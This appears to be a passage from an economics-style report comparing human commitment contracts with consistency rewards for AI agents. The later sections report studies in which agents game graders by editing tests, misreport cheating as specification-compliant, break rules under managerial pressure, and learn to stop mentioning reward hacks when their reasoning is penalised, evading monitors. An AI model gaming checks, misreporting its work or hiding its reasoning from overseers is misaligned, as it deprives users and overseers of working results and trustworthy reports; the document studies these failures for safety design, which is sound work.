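A randomly chosen half then received an offer to make the plan binding. Clients who accepted would pay a penalty if they fell three instalments behind, and the bank would give the money to charity. They chose the amount when they signed, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. A quarter of the sample could open an account that only blocked withdrawals, on the same terms as the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. The remaining quarter, the control group, received no further offer.

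| | Instalments with a penalty | Blocked withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an account | 27% | 42% |
| Extra savings per person offered the account | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Clients who completed the instalment plan | 45% | – |
| Clients who never made a second deposit | 31% | 79% |

The instalment account did very well compared with the control group, which saved only 27 pesos on average, but 63 of the account's 114 clients defaulted. Most of them lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, so they paid for a commitment that had barely increased their savings.

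The contract was not especially harsh. Clients could be two instalments behind at any time, and could leave without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the area, though nobody used these exemptions.

### Were the penalties too weak?

John's explanation is that many clients chose a penalty too small to overcome their present bias, the mistake Heidhues and Kőszegi had predicted. About 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

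The timing of the defaults also suggests that some clients made a mistake in signing. 31% of clients stopped after the opening deposit. If they had signed sensible contracts and then had bad luck, defaults should have been spread over the months of the plan. People in the sample reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8% a week, which is far too low to explain so many early defaults.

To find out who was making the mistake, John measured present bias and people's awareness of temptation. She classed people as present-biased if they demanded more money to wait a month starting now than to wait a month starting later. She also asked them to imagine winning ten free restaurant nights to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. She used the difference to measure perceived temptation.

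Present-biased people who reported little temptation were more likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported more temptation tended to stay away, and the ones who did sign up chose higher penalties. One would expect this if people who know their weakness realise that a small penalty won't work and a large one is risky.

These measures leave most of the defaults unexplained, though. Only 22% of defaulters tested as present-biased, compared with 17% of the whole sample. John suspects that the test missed many cases, because it could not properly classify the more than a third of people who always chose the earlier payment. More importantly, she did not assign penalties at random, so her experiment can't show that larger penalties would have led more clients to finish their plans.

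She considered several other explanations. The tropical storm that reached the region in December can't explain the 41 accounts already in default by then. Defaulters had not overestimated their future income significantly more than successful clients had, and living farther from the bank did not predict default. Conflict at home has better support, since clients with less say in household decisions defaulted more often. A larger penalty might have helped these clients argue for setting money aside, or it might only have increased their losses.

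Other evidence also suggests that people know little about their own present bias. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people decide over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions implied that they understood only 9–18% of this bias and expected a β of about 0.97 or 0.98, so they would have seen little need for a penalty.

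People also seem to choose weak deadlines. In an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), 68% of participants set themselves binding deadlines for academic essays. But Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016) note in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* that self-imposed deadlines spread the work out less effectively than deadlines set by someone else. Bisin and Hyndman later got mixed results when they offered a similar option. John reports that people who could set their own deadlines finished a single task on time more often than a control group (57% vs. 46%), but did worse when there were three tasks (37% vs. 47%).

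### Contracts to go to the gym more, and less

A person who signs a commitment contract may not have a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts for gym attendance, under which they could lose money by missing a target but not gain any by meeting it. Many accepted, and attendance rose. But about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often.

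Someone might have a good reason to want one of these contracts, but probably not both. Some people evidently misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or agreed to whatever they were offered. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their time-inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Laibson had argued that low demand for commitment doesn't prove that people don't need it, and these results suggest that high demand isn't proof of need either.

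Carrera and colleagues also used a model of present bias to estimate the contracts' effect on welfare. They concluded that although the contracts increased exercise, offering them made people worse off on average, and that a simple payment for each visit would have done much more good. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people value exercise and money.

A defender of commitment contracts could reply that these people had not sought one out. In *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts*, Bhattacharya, Garber and Goldhaber-Fiebert (2015) studied more than 4,000 people who had sought one out, and randomly nudged each person towards a contract of 8 or 20 weeks. People nudged towards the longer contract tended to choose it, and were more likely to meet their exercise goals and to sign another contract afterwards.

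Even so, their theoretical analysis shows that such a nudge can lower a person's welfare while making her more likely to reach her goal. For example, she might keep exercising through a month when she badly needed the time for something else, and her record would look like a success.

### Who gains and who loses

Success rates vary widely from one kind of contract to another. The table uses figures that John collected from earlier studies.

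| Commitment | Took it up | Measure of success | Succeeded, among those who took it up | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | Attended at least one | 34% | 90–135 rupees |
| Bets on one's own weight loss | – | Won the bet | 20% | $143 on average |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | Kept the pledge | 63% | $58 on average |
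| Payments that depend on an alcohol test | 32–49% | Passed the test | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day |

The heaviest losses were in the weight-loss bets studied by Burger and Lynham (2010), where four in five bettors lost their stake. In the blood-pressure study by Bai and colleagues (2018), two thirds of the patients who paid in advance never came to a visit, so they lost their money and got no medical benefit.

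People can miss a target without being harmed. A bettor who loses five kilos instead of ten forfeits the stake but may still be glad of the bet. John accepts this, and notes that smokers and drinkers may cut down even if they fail the test. This defense is less convincing for the patients who never saw the doctor, or for the 31 clients in her study who lost everything they had put into the account.

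Another defence is that the benefits to people who succeed outweigh the losses of those who fail. Penalties in John's experiment came to 11,370 pesos, or 223 pesos for each of the 51 clients who completed their plans. If each of them got a net benefit of at least 223 pesos from reaching the goal, they could in principle have compensated everyone who defaulted. This may well have been the case, since 223 pesos was only about 8% of their average savings goal. The charities also benefited from the penalties.

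The smoking contract does even better by the same calculation. Of every 100 people who signed, about 66 lost money, some 18,300 pesos in total, and about 27 quit because of the contract. That is roughly 680 pesos for each person who quit, or $16 at the exchange rate in John's study, and giving up smoking is surely worth more than that. But in both cases, the people who benefited did not compensate those who lost money, whose self-control the contract had failed to improve.

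Higher savings or spending can also hide other costs, such as interest on loans. In John's experiment, the people who could block withdrawals were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to buy what they had planned to save for. They were also 12 points more likely to have borrowed for it, in an area where informal loans cost 10–20% a month. The instalment account increased purchases by a similar amount without a significant rise in borrowing.

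John let clients order the instalment account again, which involved a new savings plan and a lot of paperwork. About two thirds of the successful clients did, but only 29% of those who had defaulted. Some may have declined because they had nothing more to save for, though the low figure for defaulters suggests that many regretted signing. The phone experiment had a more favourable result. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that participants said they were less likely to lose sleep over their phones or use them to procrastinate. These are self-reports by people who knew they were in a study, but unlike a count of minutes, they describe how people's lives went.

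Preventing people from choosing badly is difficult. John points out that a bank could offer only contracts with large penalties, but this would put off people who don't know they need a large penalty and people for whom a small one would be enough. A government could make saving compulsory, but it would need to know a great deal about what people want. Of her two accounts, the one with penalties raised savings almost three times as much but also did more damage to the people who failed.

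### Paying people to predict themselves correctly

Savings and smoking contracts penalise people for abandoning a plan they want to carry out. Paying people to predict their own behaviour accurately is different, because someone who expects to fail can earn the money by predicting failure. Little evidence exists on how such payments affect people, and most of it concerns their forecasts.

Paying people for accuracy can make their forecasts more realistic. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite experiments from 1997 in which people estimated how long a task would take them. Their estimates became less optimistic when they were paid for accuracy and more optimistic when they were paid for finishing quickly.

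But even a payment designed to reward honesty can distort what people say about themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* examined a method in which people state their chance of succeeding at a task. A random draw then determines whether their prize depends on their performance or on a lottery with known odds, and the higher the chance they stated, the more likely it is to depend on their performance. Someone who cares only about the prize does best by reporting honestly, but many people like to bet on their own ability. They reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones, and such motives accounted for at least 68% of what would normally have counted as overconfidence.

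The phone experiment also paid participants for accurately predicting their own use. According to *Digital Addiction* (2021), an early version of the study, they were still partly naive about both their self-control and their habits. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to think harder about what they will do, but it can't teach them what they don't know about themselves.

It is less clear whether paying people for accurate predictions also changes what they do. Suppose a woman predicts that she will spend 100 minutes a day on social media, but would spend 130 without the payment. The payment gives her a reason to stop at 100, so it works like a commitment device. If she would have spent only 80 minutes without it, the same payment gives her a reason to scroll for another 20. She might also predict 100 deliberately to bind herself, knowing that she will go over unless money is at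 stake.

Telling these effects apart would take an experiment with three groups. One group would make forecasts without payment. The other two would make forecasts expecting to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers would then tell one of them that it would get a fixed sum instead. Comparing the unpaid group's forecasts with those of the other two would show how the money affects what people say, and comparing the behaviour of the two groups that had expected payment for accuracy would show how it affects what they do. No field experiment of this kind seems to exist yet.

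## How far the human case applies to trained agents

What economists know about commitment devices applies to a trained agent only as far as the agent resembles a person who binds herself. The case for binding a person with a penalty, rather than with ropes like those of Ulysses, rests on five premises:

1. She has a predictable way of going wrong, which she can foresee.
2. Her earlier statement reflects better judgement than her later act.
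3. Useful information arrives between the two.
4. Some penalty stops the mistake without stopping her from using the information.
5. She chooses the binding herself, and her own welfare is what counts.

For an agent, the earlier statement is a self-prediction or a declaration, and the penalty for acting differently is losing the consistency reward.

### What plays the part of temptation

People abandon plans partly because of present bias. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked for something similar in seven models, using a questionnaire that measures people's impatience through 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. All seven were patient. Adding a sentence about being under pressure made their discount rate 2.8 times higher in a new conversation. When the same sentence came after the model had answered once, the rate was 12.6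 times higher than in its first answers. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer, in which case most of the apparent impatience was deference to the user.

Yielding to pressure is therefore a better analogue of giving in to temptation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance with a rule collapsed in every model when a manager authorised a breach or the prompt cited a board policy on costs. Grok and DeepSeek also no longer complied reliably when the rule used weaker wording than "must".

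Another candidate is a shortcut that games a grader. Ozer and Nti gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas about such choices, yet it cheated in 103 of 120 runs. Five models cheated, and they acknowledged the conflict in their written reasoning in 97% of the runs where they did so.

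The instructions were ambiguous, so this may not be weakness of will, although it looks like it. The agent was told to follow the specification and also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. Few smokers quit because someone tells them that health comes first, so whatever went wrong in these agents was much easier to correct than a craving.

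Drift over a long task is the weakest parallel between people and agents. Oota and colleagues found that agents follow long plans less faithfully than short ones, but this may be closer to losing one's place than to giving in. If so, a reminder of the plan would help more than a penalty.

Agents are poor at foreseeing these failures. On six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. An economist would call such an agent naive. Its trainer can predict its behaviour better by measuring it, so the first premise holds more for the trainer than for the agent. Even then, a rate measured in new conversations may be a bad guide to what the agent does after a user has asked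 twice.

### When the earlier statement is the worse guide

GPT-5.6's written refusals were better than its later conduct, and a user would have benefited from holding it to them. But an agent checking a popular software library for security flaws might reasonably predict, from the library's good reputation alone, that it will report the library as safe. If it then reads the code and finds a function that lets an attacker run forbidden commands, a consistency reward would still reward it for reporting the library as safe.

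Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses a related case in which the agent has already found the flaw. A reliable reviewer then mistakenly warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without identifying an error. Agolli argues that the agent need not withdraw its conclusion, even if it accepts the warning, because whatever sustains the conclusion may depend on signs of sound reasoning that the agent cannot use when assessing itself.

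Agolli also points out that a good overall record says little about the cases where two judgements conflict. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Its prediction names the right one 90% of the time, its later judgement is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The two conflict in 14% of cases:

prediction right, later judgement wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

prediction wrong, later judgement right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%

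Holding the agent to its prediction would therefore be a mistake in about two thirds of conflicts, even though the prediction is usually right. If the later judgement were right only 80% of the time, perhaps because users were pressuring the agent, the prediction would be the better choice in 69% of conflicts.

More information does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. This may be because an agent reviewing its work is swayed by the reasoning that produced it. However, the agents were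 forecasting success, and an agent can misjudge its chances and still learn which action is best.

A developer has to find out which judgement is better for each kind of decision, and cannot learn this by rewarding agreement. Agolli argues that an agent can reach agreement by making either judgement worse. Agolli would treat a conflict between them as a reason to check further, qualify the report or delay acting, without deciding in advance which judgement to follow.

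### Information and pressure arrive together

Agents typically gather useful information as they work, by searching, reading and testing. But an agent built on a language model receives much of this information as text, and it can also be pressured through text. For example, the travel agent receives both a cancellation notice and an insistent user's messages as text.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides resistance to sycophancy into two requirements. The first, pressure independence, says that for a question *Q* and context *C*, adding a statement of authority *P* should leave the model's probabilities over answers unchanged:

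π(answer | *P*, *C*, *Q*) = π(answer | no pressure, *C*, *Q*)

The other requirement, evidence responsiveness, is that an answer should take account of the evidence in the context. A model that resists its user but also ignores the evidence can meet the first requirement and fail the second. The paper's reward therefore has a separate term for each requirement, whereas a plain consistency reward does not separate them.

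Pressure is not always easy to distinguish from information. A manager's permission to break a rule releases the agent from that rule if the manager has the right to give it, and is mere pressure otherwise. So an agent that never responds to authority would be as badly designed as one that always does.

### Whether a penalty can tell them apart

A penalty works as intended if it is larger than the gain from the mistake and smaller than the gain from a good departure. For the present-biased person with occasional bad days, the second gain was much larger than the first.

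There may be no consistency weight *w* that deters a trained agent from cheating but still lets it change plans for good reason. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 when all tests pass. An agent that has declared it will follow the specification gains 1 by cheating, so *w* must be above 1 to deter it. In another task, the agent declares that it will use a certain software library, then finds the library unavailable. Switching to a different library also gains it 1, so any *w* that deters cheating would deter the switch too. A grader that an agent can fool gives the same reward for a trick as for honest work, so the size of the gain doesn't distinguish them.

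The developer can lower the gain from cheating, for instance with tests that the agent can't see, so that a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. Or the agent can include an exception in its prediction, saying that it will switch approaches if a library is unavailable. It would then not be punished for switching.

Models respond unevenly to deterrence, such as a warning about oversight. In half of their runs, Ozer and Nti told the model in the prompt that a human auditor would review every file change.

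| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The breakdown by model was exploratory, and the overall effect in the five preregistered models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A warning also differs from a training penalty. Still, the variation between models is a reason to measure each model's response before choosing a penalty, just as the savers who picked the smallest penalty needed a better idea of how tempted they would be.

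A penalty also only works if the cheating is detected. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini never did. Across all five models, 22% of the reports on cheating runs claimed that the code followed the specification when it didn't. A checker that compared an agent's declaration with its final report would have given the consistency reward in many of these cases.

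### The trainer does the binding

The fifth premise fails outright, because the trainer, not the agent, decides to impose a consistency reward, and does so for the sake of users and the developer. This is more like an employer instructing an expert than a saver locking an account.

The mathematics of commitment still applies after this change, because it requires a disagreement between two parties, who need not be the same person. Amador and colleagues apply their savings model to a parent and a child who divides time between school and leisure. The child knows how much leisure is worth that day but gives schooling too little weight. A minimum amount of schooling then serves the same purpose as a minimum level of savings.

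Economists call the general problem delegation. In the standard version, which comes from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, a principal decides which actions to allow, and a better-informed agent with somewhat different aims picks one of them. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes Holmström's main example, which can easily be restated in terms of money.

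Suppose a purchasing agent learns the right amount to spend on a job, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent always prefers to spend *b* dollars more than that. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and the right amount. The best rule is a spending limit, and the limit should equal the average right amount in the cases where it binds. It binds whenever the right amount is above the limit minus *b*, so:

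limit = (limit − *b* + 100) / 2, which gives limit = 100 − *b*

This holds until *b* reaches 50. Above 50, the principal does best by fixing the amount at $50. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average loss.

| Agent's bias (*b*) | Best rule | Typical error under that rule | Typical error with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Spend up to $90 | $9.30 | $10 |
| $30 | Spend up to $70 | $23.20 | $30 |
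| $50 | Always spend $50 | $28.90 | $50 |

At a bias of $30, full discretion is slightly worse than a fixed $50, but a limit of $70 is better than both. The agent should get more discretion as its aims come closer to the principal's and as its information matters more. If the right amount could only lie between $40 and $60, an agent with a bias of $10 should get no discretion, because its information would be worth too little.

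*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that simple limits of this kind are best when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. In that model, the principal cannot pay the agent based on what the agent chooses, whereas a consistency reward does depend on the agent's choice. Delegation theory therefore applies most directly to permissions, such as spending limits and access to tools. It applies to a consistency reward only when *w* is so large that the reward works like a prohibition on departing from the prediction.

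Holmström's example also assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias and that the bias never varies. This is optimistic for models that behave differently when a user repeats a question. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) consider a principal who is uncertain about the agent's preferences and chooses the rule with the best worst case. If the decision is a single quantity, such as an amount to spend, a range of permitted values is still the best rule. Uncertainty can even justify giving the agent more discretion.

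A developer also decides what information an agent gets. Anesi and Seidmann find that when the bias is intermediate, a principal can do better with an agent who can't tell certain situations apart than with a fully informed one. So a developer could hide information from an agent instead of restricting what it does, but would need to know a lot about the agent's aims to choose what to hide.

### When other people react to the rule

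In the delegation model, the principal restricts the agent only because their aims differ. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives a reason for rules that applies even when the decision-maker has the right aims and good judgement.

Their clearest example is building houses on a flood plain. Suppose the houses would be worth 10 to their owners, flood defences would cost 30, and a flood without them would do damage worth 50. Once the houses exist, a sensible government builds the defences. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and society ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had built there. If the government could bind itself never to build defences, nobody would build there.

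The government's mistake is not short-sightedness, since it weighs all the future effects of each decision correctly. By the time it decides, however, people have already acted on what they expected. The same thing happens with inflation in Kydland and Prescott's model:

unemployment = λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation) + natural rate

For any given level of expected inflation, a little extra inflation lowers unemployment, so a policymaker who decides afresh each time allows a little extra. People come to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation but no lower unemployment.

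A customer-service agent could face this problem. If refunding an angry customer always costs less than arguing, an agent that judges each case on its merits will give the refund, and customers will learn to get angry. The agent may do better overall by declaring a rule and keeping to it, even though some refusals will look like mistakes. Predictability itself is valuable here because it changes what other people do. A self-prediction that customers never see doesn't have this effect. Neither does a prediction about trains, because the operator doesn't cancel them in response to the agent's plans.

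A rule can be binding without requiring the same action every time. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require one course of action in all circumstances from rules that set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. A conditional declaration is the second kind of rule.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, combine this problem with private information. Their solution is a cap on inflation. It should leave the central bank less discretion the more the bank is tempted to depart from the plan, relative to how much its private information matters. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, Kehoe adds that a bank with no private information could simply be told what to do. He also proposes that the Federal Reserve announce numerical targets and explain itself in detail to Congress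 whenever it misses one by more than a set amount. An agent could similarly explain itself when it departs from a declaration, provided someone checks the explanation.

### Where the parallel with people breaks down

A commitment contract penalizes a person for breaking a commitment but leaves their character mostly unchanged. On a bad day, they can compare the task with the penalty and choose the penalty. Training, however, changes the agent itself. After deployment, the agent no longer receives a consistency reward, so it has no penalty to weigh and acts on the tendencies it learned in training. A modest *w* therefore lets it depart from its prediction only if training included cases where doing so earned more reward. Temporary payments also had a small lasting effect on the phone users.

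The economics of commitment takes people's present bias as given, but training can change an agent, so a developer can also try to remove its tendency to cheat instead of penalising the cheating. Without being given a sentence about priorities, the two Claude models followed the specification and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs, so this tendency varies with how developers build and train a model.

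Another difference is that many copies of an agent run the same policy. In John's savings experiment, each client chose whether to sign, and one client's bad choice did not affect the others. A badly set consistency weight affects every copy of an agent. If a situation that calls for a change of plan arises once in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks will include about a hundred, and a rigid policy may fail in all of them. A second copy is also unlikely to notice the problem, whereas Ulysses' crew might have noticed a fire.

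Overseers can also rerun a case with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person's life. Ozer and Nti did this when they added the sentence about priorities and kept the tasks and tools the same. To learn why a travel agent switched to the coach, an overseer could remove the cancellation notice and check whether the agent still switches as often. The method is less reliable when the agent can tell that it is being tested, or when the overseer can't restore the original situation.

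Amador and colleagues note that the trade-off between commitment and flexibility disappears when an outsider can verify what the person has learned. Overseers of an agent can often use reruns and logs to check whether an operator cancelled a train or a library was unavailable. They can then exempt the agent from the penalty for such events and don't have to guess how large it should be.

### Which lessons carry over

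Estimates of human present bias don't apply to trained agents, because a model's failures depend on its training and on the conversation. The evidence on who signs commitment contracts doesn't apply either, because agents don't choose theirs. For agents as for people, a penalty is useful only if it is larger than the gain from a mistake and smaller than the gain from a good departure. If no penalty meets that condition, developers have to correct the fault, improve the grader or write the exception into the declaration.

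The case for tight limits is strongest when an agent's aims differ from its principal's and the information only the agent has matters little, or when other people would exploit its willingness to make exceptions. Tight limits are hardest to justify for an agent with sound aims that learns important facts while it works, especially if an overseer can check those facts afterwards.

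## How much weight training should give to predictability

A developer who uses a consistency reward has to set its weight, *w*, and the right value differs from one action to the next. It depends mainly on how much harm the agent would do by departing from its prediction when it shouldn't, compared with following the prediction when it should depart.

### Moving money and debugging code

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department has declared that it will pay a $10,000 invoice into the supplier's usual account. An email then arrives with new bank details. If the details are genuine and the agent uses the old account, the payment bounces and the company owes a $50 late fee. If they come from a fraudster and the agent uses them, the $10,000 is gone. Switching makes sense only if the agent's probability *p* that the email is genuine satisfies:

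50*p* > 10,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 99.5%

Another agent has said it will fix a bug in one part of a program, then sees signs that the bug is elsewhere. If the bug is elsewhere and the agent keeps to its plan, it wastes an hour. If the bug is where it first thought and the agent switches, it wastes ten minutes, because the tests fail and it restores the old code. The agent should switch once it is more than 14% sure that the bug is elsewhere.

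The table shows the average loss if 97% of such emails are genuine and the signs of a different fault are right 60% of the time. Asking means either phoning the supplier, which costs $5 in staff time, or taking 15 minutes from a colleague who knows the program.

| | New bank details | Signs of a different fault |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the plan | $48.50 | 36 minutes |
| Always switch | $300 | 4 minutes |
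| Always ask first | $5 | 15 minutes |

If the task reward included these losses in full and the agents judged the probabilities correctly, both would choose well between keeping and switching without any consistency reward. A consistency reward is useful when one of those conditions fails. Suppose the payments agent is 99.9% sure of every email. It expects to gain about $40 by switching, so a consistency reward worth slightly more than that keeps it to its plan and cuts the average loss from $300 to $48.50. But a consistency reward worth an hour's work would stop the programming agent from ever switching and raise its average loss from 4 minutes to 36.

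### What should raise or lower the weight

| | Paying a supplier | Debugging a test copy of a program |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Rarely | Yes, by restoring the old code |
| How often does new information change the best action? | Seldom | Often |
| Who has that information? | The supplier, who can confirm it | Mostly the agent, which has just read the code |
| Can an overseer act on a forecast? | Yes, before the payment goes out | Seldom, since the agent makes many small changes an hour |
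| Who else relies on the plan? | The treasurer, who sets cash aside | Anyone editing the same files |

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to give predictability more weight, partly because training tends to understate that risk. The worst outcomes are rare, so a training run may contain few or none, and the task reward then gives the agent little reason to avoid them. Doubts about the agent's judgement are another reason, as with the agents that predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Delegation theory also supports a higher weight when the doubts are about the agent's aims.

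A forecast helps an overseer only if the overseer reads it in time and can stop the action. Suppose one payment plan in 200 would lose $10,000, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones. Review then saves an average of $25 per plan. If the agent abandons a fifth of its reviewed plans for unreviewed ones that are bad just as often, review saves only $20. Perfect adherence is therefore worth an extra $5 per plan, minus the value of the good departures it prevents.

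An agent working in unfamiliar surroundings will often have good reason to change its plans, because it wrote them with little information. But its judgement is also least tested there. When mistakes are easy to correct, the developer can accept that risk and let the agent try things. When a mistake would be permanent, neither the old plan nor the agent's new idea deserves much confidence, and the agent should stop and ask.

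The weight training gives to predictability should depend on the action an agent is taking, not on its job. A programming agent about to delete a customer database needs as much restraint as a payments agent about to send money. But when a payments agent is only deciding which invoice to read first, it needs no more restraint than a programming agent trying out a fix.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen

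*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate judgement. It thinks rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model.

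The payments agent arguably meets all three conditions. If fraudsters learn that an email is enough to redirect its payments, they will send more fraudulent emails, and the share of genuine ones will fall below 97%. A firm rule against changing bank details based on an email protects the company from current fraud and gives fraudsters less reason to try.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that bright lines make a model's actions easier to test, and that the company uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Anthropic's rules for customers also vary with the stakes. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as finance and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

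OpenAI relies more on written policy. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which the company revises as it learns from use, describes how its models should behave and whose instructions should prevail in a conflict. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning. Users and developers cannot override a small set of hard rules, most of them prohibitions, but they can change a larger set of defaults, which OpenAI uses to make behaviour "predictable and controllable at scale". A model may adjust its tone to suit the conversation, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness only when explicitly instructed, so that the change is visible.

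OpenAI argues against relying on a very capable model to work out the right behaviour from a short list of goals, because intelligence does not settle which values should prevail when they conflict, and because people cannot debate a boundary nobody has written down. It expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models act more independently. However, it also expects trust in autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions that explicit rules may not capture, such as respecting the scope of their authority and avoiding bad surprises.

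For actions with side effects, OpenAI asks its models to weigh completing the task quickly and well against minimising irreversible actions and keeping what they do in proportion to the objective. This resembles giving predictability more weight as the stakes rise, although the model decides how much.

The companies agree on a few firm limits but differ over how much written policy should cover the rest. Their documents deal with behaviour that people can anticipate from published principles, while a consistency reward depends on whether the agent acts as it said it would. A model could follow every published rule and still predict its own actions badly, so the documents help a developer decide where predictability matters, but not what value to give *w*.

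### Low trust and bad generalisation

Askell and colleagues give a strong argument for restraint while trust is low. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without anyone noticing, possibly even the model itself. They therefore want Claude to avoid undermining legitimate oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. An agent with bad judgement may be just as confident as one with good judgement, so confidence alone shouldn't exempt an agent from a limit.

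Tests support this caution. OpenAI measured how often its models followed the Model Spec across a range of scenarios, and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These models are no longer its newest, and OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by recent policies. In programming tests by Ozer and Nti, five of seven models took a shortcut that contradicted the specification.

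The opposing argument is that training an agent to follow a rule can also change how it behaves where the rule doesn't apply. Askell and colleagues imagine training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations. Similarly, if a consistency reward repeatedly favours an agent for buying tickets on cancelled trains because it predicted it would, the agent might learn that matching its predictions matters more than getting the traveller there.

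The example about emotions is hypothetical, but there is evidence for the broader claim that narrow training can have wide effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave on unrelated subjects. The trained behaviour was harmful, so this does not show that rules generalise worse than judgement. The behaviour training in *Self-CTRL* is more relevant, since it rewarded a model for following its own rules. Refusals of harmless prompts rose to 10%, but Pres and colleagues do not consider this a substantial increase, so it is only weak evidence of bad generalisation.

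These arguments are easier to reconcile because a limit on what an agent can do need not come from training. The company's bank can require a second person to approve any new payee, which stops the fraudulent payment whatever the agent has learned and doesn't train it to be rigid. When a limit does have to come from training, Askell and colleagues recommend explaining the reason for it, so that the model can recognise cases the rule's author did not foresee.

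Low trust should also be temporary, but an agent that always keeps to its declarations gives its developer no evidence about whether its departures would have been wise. The developer can get that evidence by having the agent carry out its original plan and record the departure it would have made, then trying both in a copy of the environment. If the proposed departures turn out well across many cases, including ones with attempted fraud, the developer has a reason to give predictability less weight.

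### When pressure changes only what the model writes

Penalizing a model for mismatches between its statements and its actions can change either one. In the worst case, the penalty trains the model to stop mentioning what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

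If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have reported an improvement even though the total number of hacks rose.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which can grow during reinforcement learning anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

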